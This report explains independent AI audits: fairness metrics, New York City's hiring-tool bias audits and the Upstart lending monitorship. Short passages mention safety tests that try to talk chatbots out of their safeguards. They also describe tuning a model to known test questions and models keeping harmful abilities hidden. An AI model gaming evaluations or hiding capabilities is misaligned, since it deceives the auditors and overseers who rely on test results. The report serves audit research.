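# Independent audits of AI in finance, health and education: what they have achieved, and the case for religious and values-based criteria

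## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated requirement. Banks use AI to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use it to select patients for extra care, and governments have used it to look for fraud in student grants. The people affected can rarely see how the system reached its answer, and the organisation that runs it has little incentive to find fault with it. An independent audit, or third-party audit, is carried out by someone who neither built nor operates the system and does not depend on those who do.

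Auditing is old in finance and food safety but fairly new in AI, where people use the word "audit" for anything from a journalist's data analysis to a consultant's review of a company's paperwork. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit broadly, as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations that aims to hold somebody to account.

### The parts of an audit

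Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. In an audit of that model, the bank is the auditee. The audit criterion is the stated requirement the auditor judges the evidence against, for instance that women's approval rate must be at least 80 per cent of men's. The evidence might be last year's applications and the decisions on them. The auditor uses it to reach a finding on whether the bank met the requirement, then writes a report. Someone, such as the bank's board or a regulator, then needs the power to act on the report.

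An audit needs precise criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out the requirement that criteria let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can get. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague to meet it. The requirement also separates an audit from a risk or impact assessment, which can end in an open list of concerns instead of a definite opinion. Lam and colleagues, who work with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, also want at least part of the result made public, since a company under no outside pressure has little reason to change anything.

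Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information that other people have to understand and use, so an audit changes nothing by itself. Sometimes an audit does lead to action. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the fine that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, imposed on TikTok over its use of children's data. But Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law firms, regulators, consultancies and civil society, and found that only a subset produced the accountability the auditors wanted. An ineffective audit can even do harm, because a company can present it as proof of good conduct, a practice critics call audit-washing.

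### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit the company's own staff do the work, and in a second-party audit the company hires a contractor. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, contracted two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, to examine its code. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had no contract with Northpointe when it analysed the score that Northpointe sold for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

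The screening company pymetrics marketed its study as a third-party audit, and many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had paid for the work and several of its employees were among the authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the audit firm ORCAA, then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for putting the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

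Researchers disagree about how to classify outside auditors hired by the organization they audit. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor under contract "internal". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" for the hired auditor and "third-party" for one whom the auditee did not hire. Lam and colleagues count a paid auditor as independent if strict safeguards exist, such as a ban on selling the client other services, and they point out that financial auditing works this way. The disagreement matters in practice because laws that require audits typically provide for hired auditors. A fee gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, although it does not prove dependence, and researchers have measured this effect among pollution auditors in India. A sensible test of independence is therefore whether the auditor can report bad news without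 serious loss.

### Outcomes, safety and procedures

An AI audit can mean a test of outcomes, a safety test or a review of procedures. In a test of outcomes, auditors count which applicants the model turned down and check whether one group fared worse than another. In a safety test, the tester looks for dangerous behaviour and often has to provoke it, for example by trying to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards or by measuring whether it can help with a cyberattack. A review of procedures covers the organisation, including who approves a release and how well the model is guarded against theft.

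In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that, for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, testing a model cannot replace reviewing the company. They use the term "abstraction error" for checking one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A company might pass every test of its public chatbot while its staff use a riskier model that outsiders never see. An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake of relying on an organisation's paperwork, which can be in order even when its model turns away the wrong people.

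Audits also differ in who runs the tests. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, the auditor does. In indirect verification, the auditee runs the tests and hands over its evidence, and the auditor judges whether the testing was good enough. Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on indirect verification, partly because auditors who run a test themselves may lack the distance to judge it, though they grant that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Findings from either method may become outdated because companies update their systems all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

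### What the auditor can see

Black-box access lets an auditor submit cases to a system and record its outputs. For example, an auditor could send a lender's model two applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the results. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the numerical weights that training produced and the activity inside the network as it handles a case, and train the model further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of these internals. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

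Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. The evidence it provides is hard to dispute because it is the system's actual behaviour. The company gives away no trade secrets, and the same test works on different models, including retrained ones. But they concede that auditors cannot learn from such a test what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

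Casper and colleagues think auditors who only give a model inputs and check its outputs will miss too much. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors can easily miss a rare failure. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures much more efficiently, and can train the model a little further to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that it doesn't normally show. Training data and documents let the auditor trace a fault back to the decision that caused it.

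The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because they suit different questions. To count loan approvals by sex, an auditor needs little more than good records of the decisions. But repeated failed attempts from outside are weak evidence that a model *cannot* help with some dangerous task.

Auditors need a different kind of access to assess a company's procedures. Brundage and colleagues want them to read governance records and interview staff, which is about the only way to learn whether a company follows its own safety policy. They propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. The lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides, while an auditor at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

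The quality of the data can decide an audit's result, even when the audit only counts outcomes. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits in which the auditor received data of varying detail and completeness. Group totals with a little random noise added to protect individuals' privacy still allowed the auditor to measure disparities accurately, but not to work out why they arose. Incomplete records and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) both raised the risk of underestimating disparities. A disparity that shows up in such data therefore deserves to be taken seriously, while finding no disparity is much weaker evidence.

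### Who does the work

Specialist firms such as ORCAA and BABL AI sell audits of algorithms. So do the "big four" accountancy firms, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that these traditional auditors, together with standard-setting and venture capital, are shaping how the practice develops. Among non-profits, METR tests general-purpose models with their developers' cooperation, while the American Civil Liberties Union investigates systems without an invitation from their owners.

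University researchers and journalists have done much of the work the public has heard of. They choose their own targets, but they have limited access to the systems they audit. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was legal. Collecting data automatically from a website can breach its terms of service, and US courts have disagreed on whether that is a crime. Regulators can also audit, and they can compel answers. Public audit offices, the state bodies that examine government spending, look at the algorithms ministries use.

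The fullest census of people involved in AI auditing, a 2022 study by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, is already out of date. The three researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed leading figures in about ten sessions, and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation on the list. They received 152 replies, 90 of them from the United States and only one each from Africa, Asia and South America. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves.

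Only 7 per cent of those auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The survey asked 43 for a link to their audit process; seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results, although 82 per cent favoured some publication in principle. Four in five had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. No first-party auditor reported a lack of access to data or technical details, compared with 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors. Those percentages are based on few people, since the sample included only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

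Ninety-five per cent of all respondents wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Formal accreditation of auditors ranked near the bottom of 13 policy options, but California has since passed a law on state-designated auditors. The survey also predates New York City's audits of hiring tools, which began in 2023, so its figures are best read as a starting point.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

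Many outcome tests begin with the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the job, loan or place. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80, like this one, is a sign of possible discrimination.

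The ratio can change sharply when groups are small. Five of 10 men and three of 10 women also gives 0.60, and a fourth woman would raise it to 0.80.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination at work, has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026, and its decision covered the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but falls harder on one group. Before the vote, the National Law Review noted the commission's statement that the change would not affect how other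 agencies apply the guidelines.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A selection rate does not measure whether the decisions were right. Consider a model that flags loan applicants as likely to default. Its false positive rate is the share it flags among applicants who would have repaid, and its false negative rate is the share it fails to flag among those who would default. The model is well calibrated if its scores match actual default rates, so that about 60 per cent of applicants with a score of 60 per cent default, and likewise for every other score. An auditor can check this separately for each group.

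In an invented example, a model gives only two scores, 60 per cent and 10 per cent. The bank refuses everyone who scores 60 per cent and lends to the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, with a score of 60% | 60, of whom 36 would default | 20, of whom 12 would default |
| Not flagged, with a score of 10% | 40, of whom 4 would default | 80, of whom 8 would default |
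| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, so scores of 60 per cent and 10 per cent match the actual rates in both groups. Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The bank approves 40 people from group A and 80 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.50.

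The bank could correct the ratio by lending to 40 more people from group A, chosen at random from the 60 it had refused, so that both groups had 80 approvals. But about 24 of the 40 extra borrowers would default, raising the default rate among group A's borrowers to 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in group B. An applicant with a score of 60 per cent would also have a two-in-three chance of getting a loan in group A but no chance in group B.

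A better model could shrink the gaps in error rates, and a perfect one would close them. But even the perfect model would approve 60 people in group A and 80 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. And as long as a model flags some people wrongly, its false positive rate depends partly on how common default is in the group. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *v* the share of flagged people who would default, and *m* the false negative rate. Then:

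false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A that is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.40, as in the table. If *v* and *m* are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ.

ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at a higher rate than white defendants. An auditor who checked only calibration would not have tested for this. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues, "You can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time". Comparing error rates gives priority to people who suffer a wrong decision. Calibration checks whether a score means the same level of risk for each group, and the impact ratio compares how loans are shared out, whatever the risk. These concerns cannot be ranked by arithmetic, so whoever writes the audit criterion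 makes a choice of values, often without saying so.

### Five questions for every audit

Older kinds of audit have gone wrong in ways that AI audits could repeat. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists auditors compromised because the auditee selected, paid or employed them, auditors who struggled to get access, vague performance standards, and findings that stayed behind nondisclosure agreements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, adds in CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect. Five questions bring most of these faults to light:

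1. Who appointed the auditor, and who paid?
2. What access did the auditor have to the system, the data, the documents and the staff?
3. Which criterion did the auditor apply, and who chose it?
4. What did the auditor find, and how much of it did the public get to read?
5. What changed afterwards?

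## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Researchers have been able to study compulsory AI audits most closely in hiring, though it lies outside finance, health and education. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to make employers obtain independent bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly enforces consumer law, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

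### What the law requires

The law applies when software scores, ranks or sorts applicants for a job at a New York office, or employees up for promotion, and the result replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. It does not cover searching a database for people to invite to apply, because they have not applied yet.

The employer's first duty is to have an audit less than a year old. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors. By the strictest definitions in the research literature, these auditors are contractors, not third parties.

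The auditor then calculates impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares selection rates between men and women, among seven racial and ethnic groups, and among all combinations of sex and race, for a total of 23 ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law requires no figures on age or disability, and auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The rule follows the federal guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to rescind, but employers in the city still need the calculation because the rule itself spells out the formula.

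Next, the employer publishes a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

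Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law is unclear about whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

The law sets no pass mark. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, employers need not take any specific action on the audit results. The final rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city discrimination laws would still apply, but other agencies enforce those.

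### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Software "substantially assists" a decision when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. All three depend on how the employer uses the output, which outsiders cannot see. If two companies lease the same program for scoring CVs, one may need an audit because it gives the score the most weight, while the other needs none because it judges that its recruiters give more weight to experience. No regulator checks that judgement in advance.

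The law also excludes tools whose weights people set entirely by hand, because the rule covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their importance. Groves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this exempts even tools whose weights someone chose in order to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July and December 2023 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They reported that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The department said it had changed the definition to give it "greater focus". Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.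 Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules. The auditors' evidence on access to data deserves more weight than their general opinion of the law, because they were describing their own work.

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, and trained 155 students to search as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267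 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

The study does not establish how many of the 95 per cent of employers with no audit report online broke the law. An employer with no report online may not use such a tool, or may use one without having heard of the law. It may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish, have sent its notices by email or post, or have put the documents where nobody finds them. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

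Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a clear motive to withhold results, since a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone who sues for discrimination, and a lawyer might reasonably judge the city's fine to be the smaller risk.

### What the published audits contain

The largest collection of the audits is in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The city keeps no central register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits by eleven auditors, with each audit covering one tool and position. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had posted anything. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but for 25 reports from 2023 the researchers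 found only 13 successors from 2024.

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, and only nine were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues, however, found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 per cent of their audits. The results differ partly because an audit can contain up to 23 ratios, so low ratios can be rare overall and still appear in many audits. Gerchick and colleagues' collection is also later and much bigger. All of its low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

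Auditors did not agree on the formula. In 54 per cent of the audits at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. More serious problems come from the measure used for scores, applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded, and pooling data from several employers.

### How a scoring tool can pass and still exclude

The scoring rate is the share of each group that scores in the top half, but few employers interview that many applicants. In this invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply, the median score is 50, and nobody scores exactly 50.

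| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 to 90 | 170 | 230 |
| Under 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Scoring rate (above the median) | 250 of 500 = 50% | 250 of 500 = 50% |
| Interview rate, if the employer sees only those over 90 | 80 of 500 = 16% | 20 of 500 = 4% |

The audit reports a perfect impact ratio of 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00, but the ratio among the people the employer actually interviews is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. The auditor has followed the rule exactly, yet readers cannot see this disparity from the published figure.

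An audit can also report a disparity that the employer's decisions don't produce. If 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women score above the median, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.67. But an employer who uses the tool only to reject the lowest scorers might turn away 25 men and 25 women, passing 95 per cent of each group.

The median does have a practical advantage, since an auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's cut-off, and a vendor's clients may each use a different one. Gerchick and colleagues accept that employers set different cut-offs, and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores. In the example above, a reader could then look up the ratio at 90.

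### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the department does not let auditors infer it. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many they left out. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 per cent lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for a large majority of applicants.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that the missing people could produce. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

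*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the highest group's selection rate, which stays fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's final rule contains a made-up audit of a CV-screening tool that is useful for testing how much missing data can change the result. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. According to a note, these figures exclude another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

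Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose race is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they have the same racial mix as the other applicants. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and if the tool rejected all 38, the impact ratio would be 0.77, still under four-fifths. Across the real audits that reported the necessary numbers, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28 per cent under the milder one.

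Because these figures are limits rather than estimates, they do not show that the tools discriminate, but they do show that a published ratio slightly above 0.80 is weak evidence of equal treatment when many applicants' demographic data are missing. Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by also publishing how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected, which the law does not require.

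### Pooled and invented data

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data. The rule sets no minimum for how much data it must contribute and does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

If an employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.50. If the same tool selected 760 of 1,900 men and 740 of 1,900 women at other employers, pooling the data gives 800 of 2,000 men and 760 of 2,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The first employer can post this figure on its website even though the tool selected its female applicants at half the rate of its male applicants. Pooling can also make an even-handed employer look worse than it is.

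Readers usually cannot tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies. They think the reports on HireVue's screening tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same analyses. That may be lawful under the rule on pooling.

There are good reasons to allow pooling, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation and a company that has never used the tool has no data. When real data is scarce, the rule also allows test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. This has worked out worse than pooling. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. With enough random scores, every group comes out about equal,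 however the tool treats real applicants.

### The case for the law

Before July 2023, no employer in the city had to publish how its hiring software treated different groups. By the end of 2024, the public could read audits of tools from 22 vendors, though doing so took patience. More than half of those audits contained a ratio that reflected poorly on the company. Researchers could work out the effect of missing data because the final rule requires auditors to count the people they leave out. Wright and colleagues observe that no law requires employers to disclose bias among the people who review applications.

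There is also a case for having started with light requirements. Few firms offered such audits in 2021, and the department said it set no requirements for test data so that good practice could develop. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its hiring tools for New York jobs, although nobody knows whether applicants fared better as a result.

This defence is much stronger for researchers than for job seekers. The law's sponsors hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid biased employers. The trained students often failed to find a report after clicking through 19 pages on average, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They also concluded that the published figures do not show whether hiring discrimination has fallen or risen since the law took effect. Better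 figures would help answer that question, as would a regulator that looked for the missing ones.

### Enforcement

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law from the administration that passed it, and had not received a significant number of complaints.

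In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The review partly explains the lack of complaints. The Comptroller's staff rang 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls were sent somewhere other than the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who never learn that software assessed them also have little reason to complain.

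The Comptroller's staff then rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department had therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply, and it still missed most of the apparent faults. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

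Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. Their account still agrees with DLA Piper's on every point they both cover.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of published audits, checks that employers renew them each year, and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to look fully into the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals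 matter more than the promises, because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department has that power and rarely uses it.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens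 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing city laws. It is uncertain how much of the added money and staff will go to hiring audits, which compete with Levine's other priorities.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

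## The outside monitor of Upstart's lending model

In December 2020 Upstart, an American online lending company, agreed to be examined by a monitor that two of its critics had also approved. No law required this examination, which went deeper than the audits that New York's employers must commission from auditors they choose themselves. The two critics were the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student debt. The monitor was Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm in Washington, which brought in the machine-learning company Sentrana and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS.

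Relman Colfax published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. They describe in detail how auditors tested a credit model in commercial use, information lenders rarely make public.

### How the monitoring came about

Upstart opened its platform in 2014. Its model helps partner banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, using information that lenders traditionally ignored, such as where an applicant went to college. Upstart said this would help people with short credit histories. In 2017 staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, sent the company a "no-action letter". The staff had no present intention of recommending action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination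 in lending (CFPB, 2020). In return they expected regular data on Upstart's lending.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and Relman Colfax never took a side. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee then learned that the model sorted colleges into eight bands by their students' average entrance-test score, with 999 colleges in the lowest band and seven in the highest. The senators objected that Upstart was judging applicants by other people's scores.

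Before any testing began, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures for more than 400 colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10 per cent more than the average for the set, the model treats it like a college outside the set whose graduates earn 10 per cent more than the average there. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model and could not say whether the old one would have given different results, so the monitoring did not settle the complaint that had prompted it.

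### What the agreement allowed

The *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which the Legal Defense Fund published, required Upstart to pay the monitor's costs up to $1.75 million. Relman Colfax was therefore a contractor by the strictest definitions, like New York's auditors. But its fee could not depend on its findings, Upstart could not dismiss it without good cause, and all three parties had to agree on any replacement. Upstart kept some control over the budget. If costs passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties had to negotiate savings, which could include fewer reports.

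Upstart had to supply the data and documents that the tests required. It could withhold source code and similar secrets, except what the monitor considered reasonably necessary. In practice, the monitor's team built a copy of the model, tested changes on it, and planned to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's own systems. This was far more than black-box access, though the safeguards for confidential data made the work much slower than a company's own testing. The agreement provided for a report every four months, but after the first, only three more were made public over almost three years.

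The parties could comment on each draft, and the monitor made the final decision where they disagreed. But it could not publish anything commercially sensitive or Upstart's specific results on any test, so readers know that one of the approval ratios fell below the monitor's threshold but not how far below. The parties also had to try to ensure that no public report implied that Upstart was legally liable.

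Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In exchange, the two groups promised not to sue it under the fair-lending laws while the agreement lasted, and not to disparage its no-action letter. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the lending itself, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart follow it, because confidentiality was the only promise a court could enforce.

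### Estimating race

Fair-lending law at the time recognised two kinds of discrimination, and the monitor tested for both. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, which includes using a close proxy for it. Disparate impact is a matter of unequal effects, and lawyers assess it in three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
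2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need?

All of this requires knowing applicants' race and sex, which US lenders generally do not record outside mortgages. New York's rules forbid auditors to guess. The monitor used Upstart's estimates, which took sex from first names and race from surname and address. The method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and its core is one multiplication:

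probability of a group, given surname and place ∝ (share of people with that surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group who live in that place)

Suppose, in a simplified case with two groups, that 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 per cent are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white. The applicant's chance of being Black is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. The monitor counted such a person as 0.56 of a Black applicant and 0.44 of a white one, rather than classifying the person as Black.

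Weighting keeps every applicant in the calculation, unlike New York's method, but it can hide differences. If every applicant had a 50 per cent chance of belonging to each group, the two approval rates would be identical however the model treated people. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

### Approvals and prices

Upstart's model predicts the risk that a borrower will default or repay early, converts the prediction into an interest rate, and declines anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. Approval therefore depends on price, so a bank with a higher maximum accepts more people but charges the additional borrowers higher rates.

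Relman Colfax compared approvals using an impact ratio, which is a group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group, such as non-Hispanic white applicants. It investigated further whenever the ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule, and the firm justified it by arguing that an automated model is easier to change and retest than a hiring procedure. The firm did not adjust for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness, because those measures may cause the disparity and may have fairer substitutes.

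In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' rate was less than 90% of their comparison group's. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. The team repeated the analysis for the third quarter and again found that the rate for Black applicants was below the 90% mark. Upstart's own figures for early 2022, which the monitor did not recalculate stage by stage, also put Black applicants below that mark, and Hispanic applicants' approval rate had by then fallen below their comparison group's. Upstart told National Mortgage News that lower approval rates for Black applicants were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

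A lender whose model shows a disparity of this kind only has to go on to the second and third steps. The disparity does not prove that the lender broke the law, and the monitor said it often finds similar disparities in other credit models.

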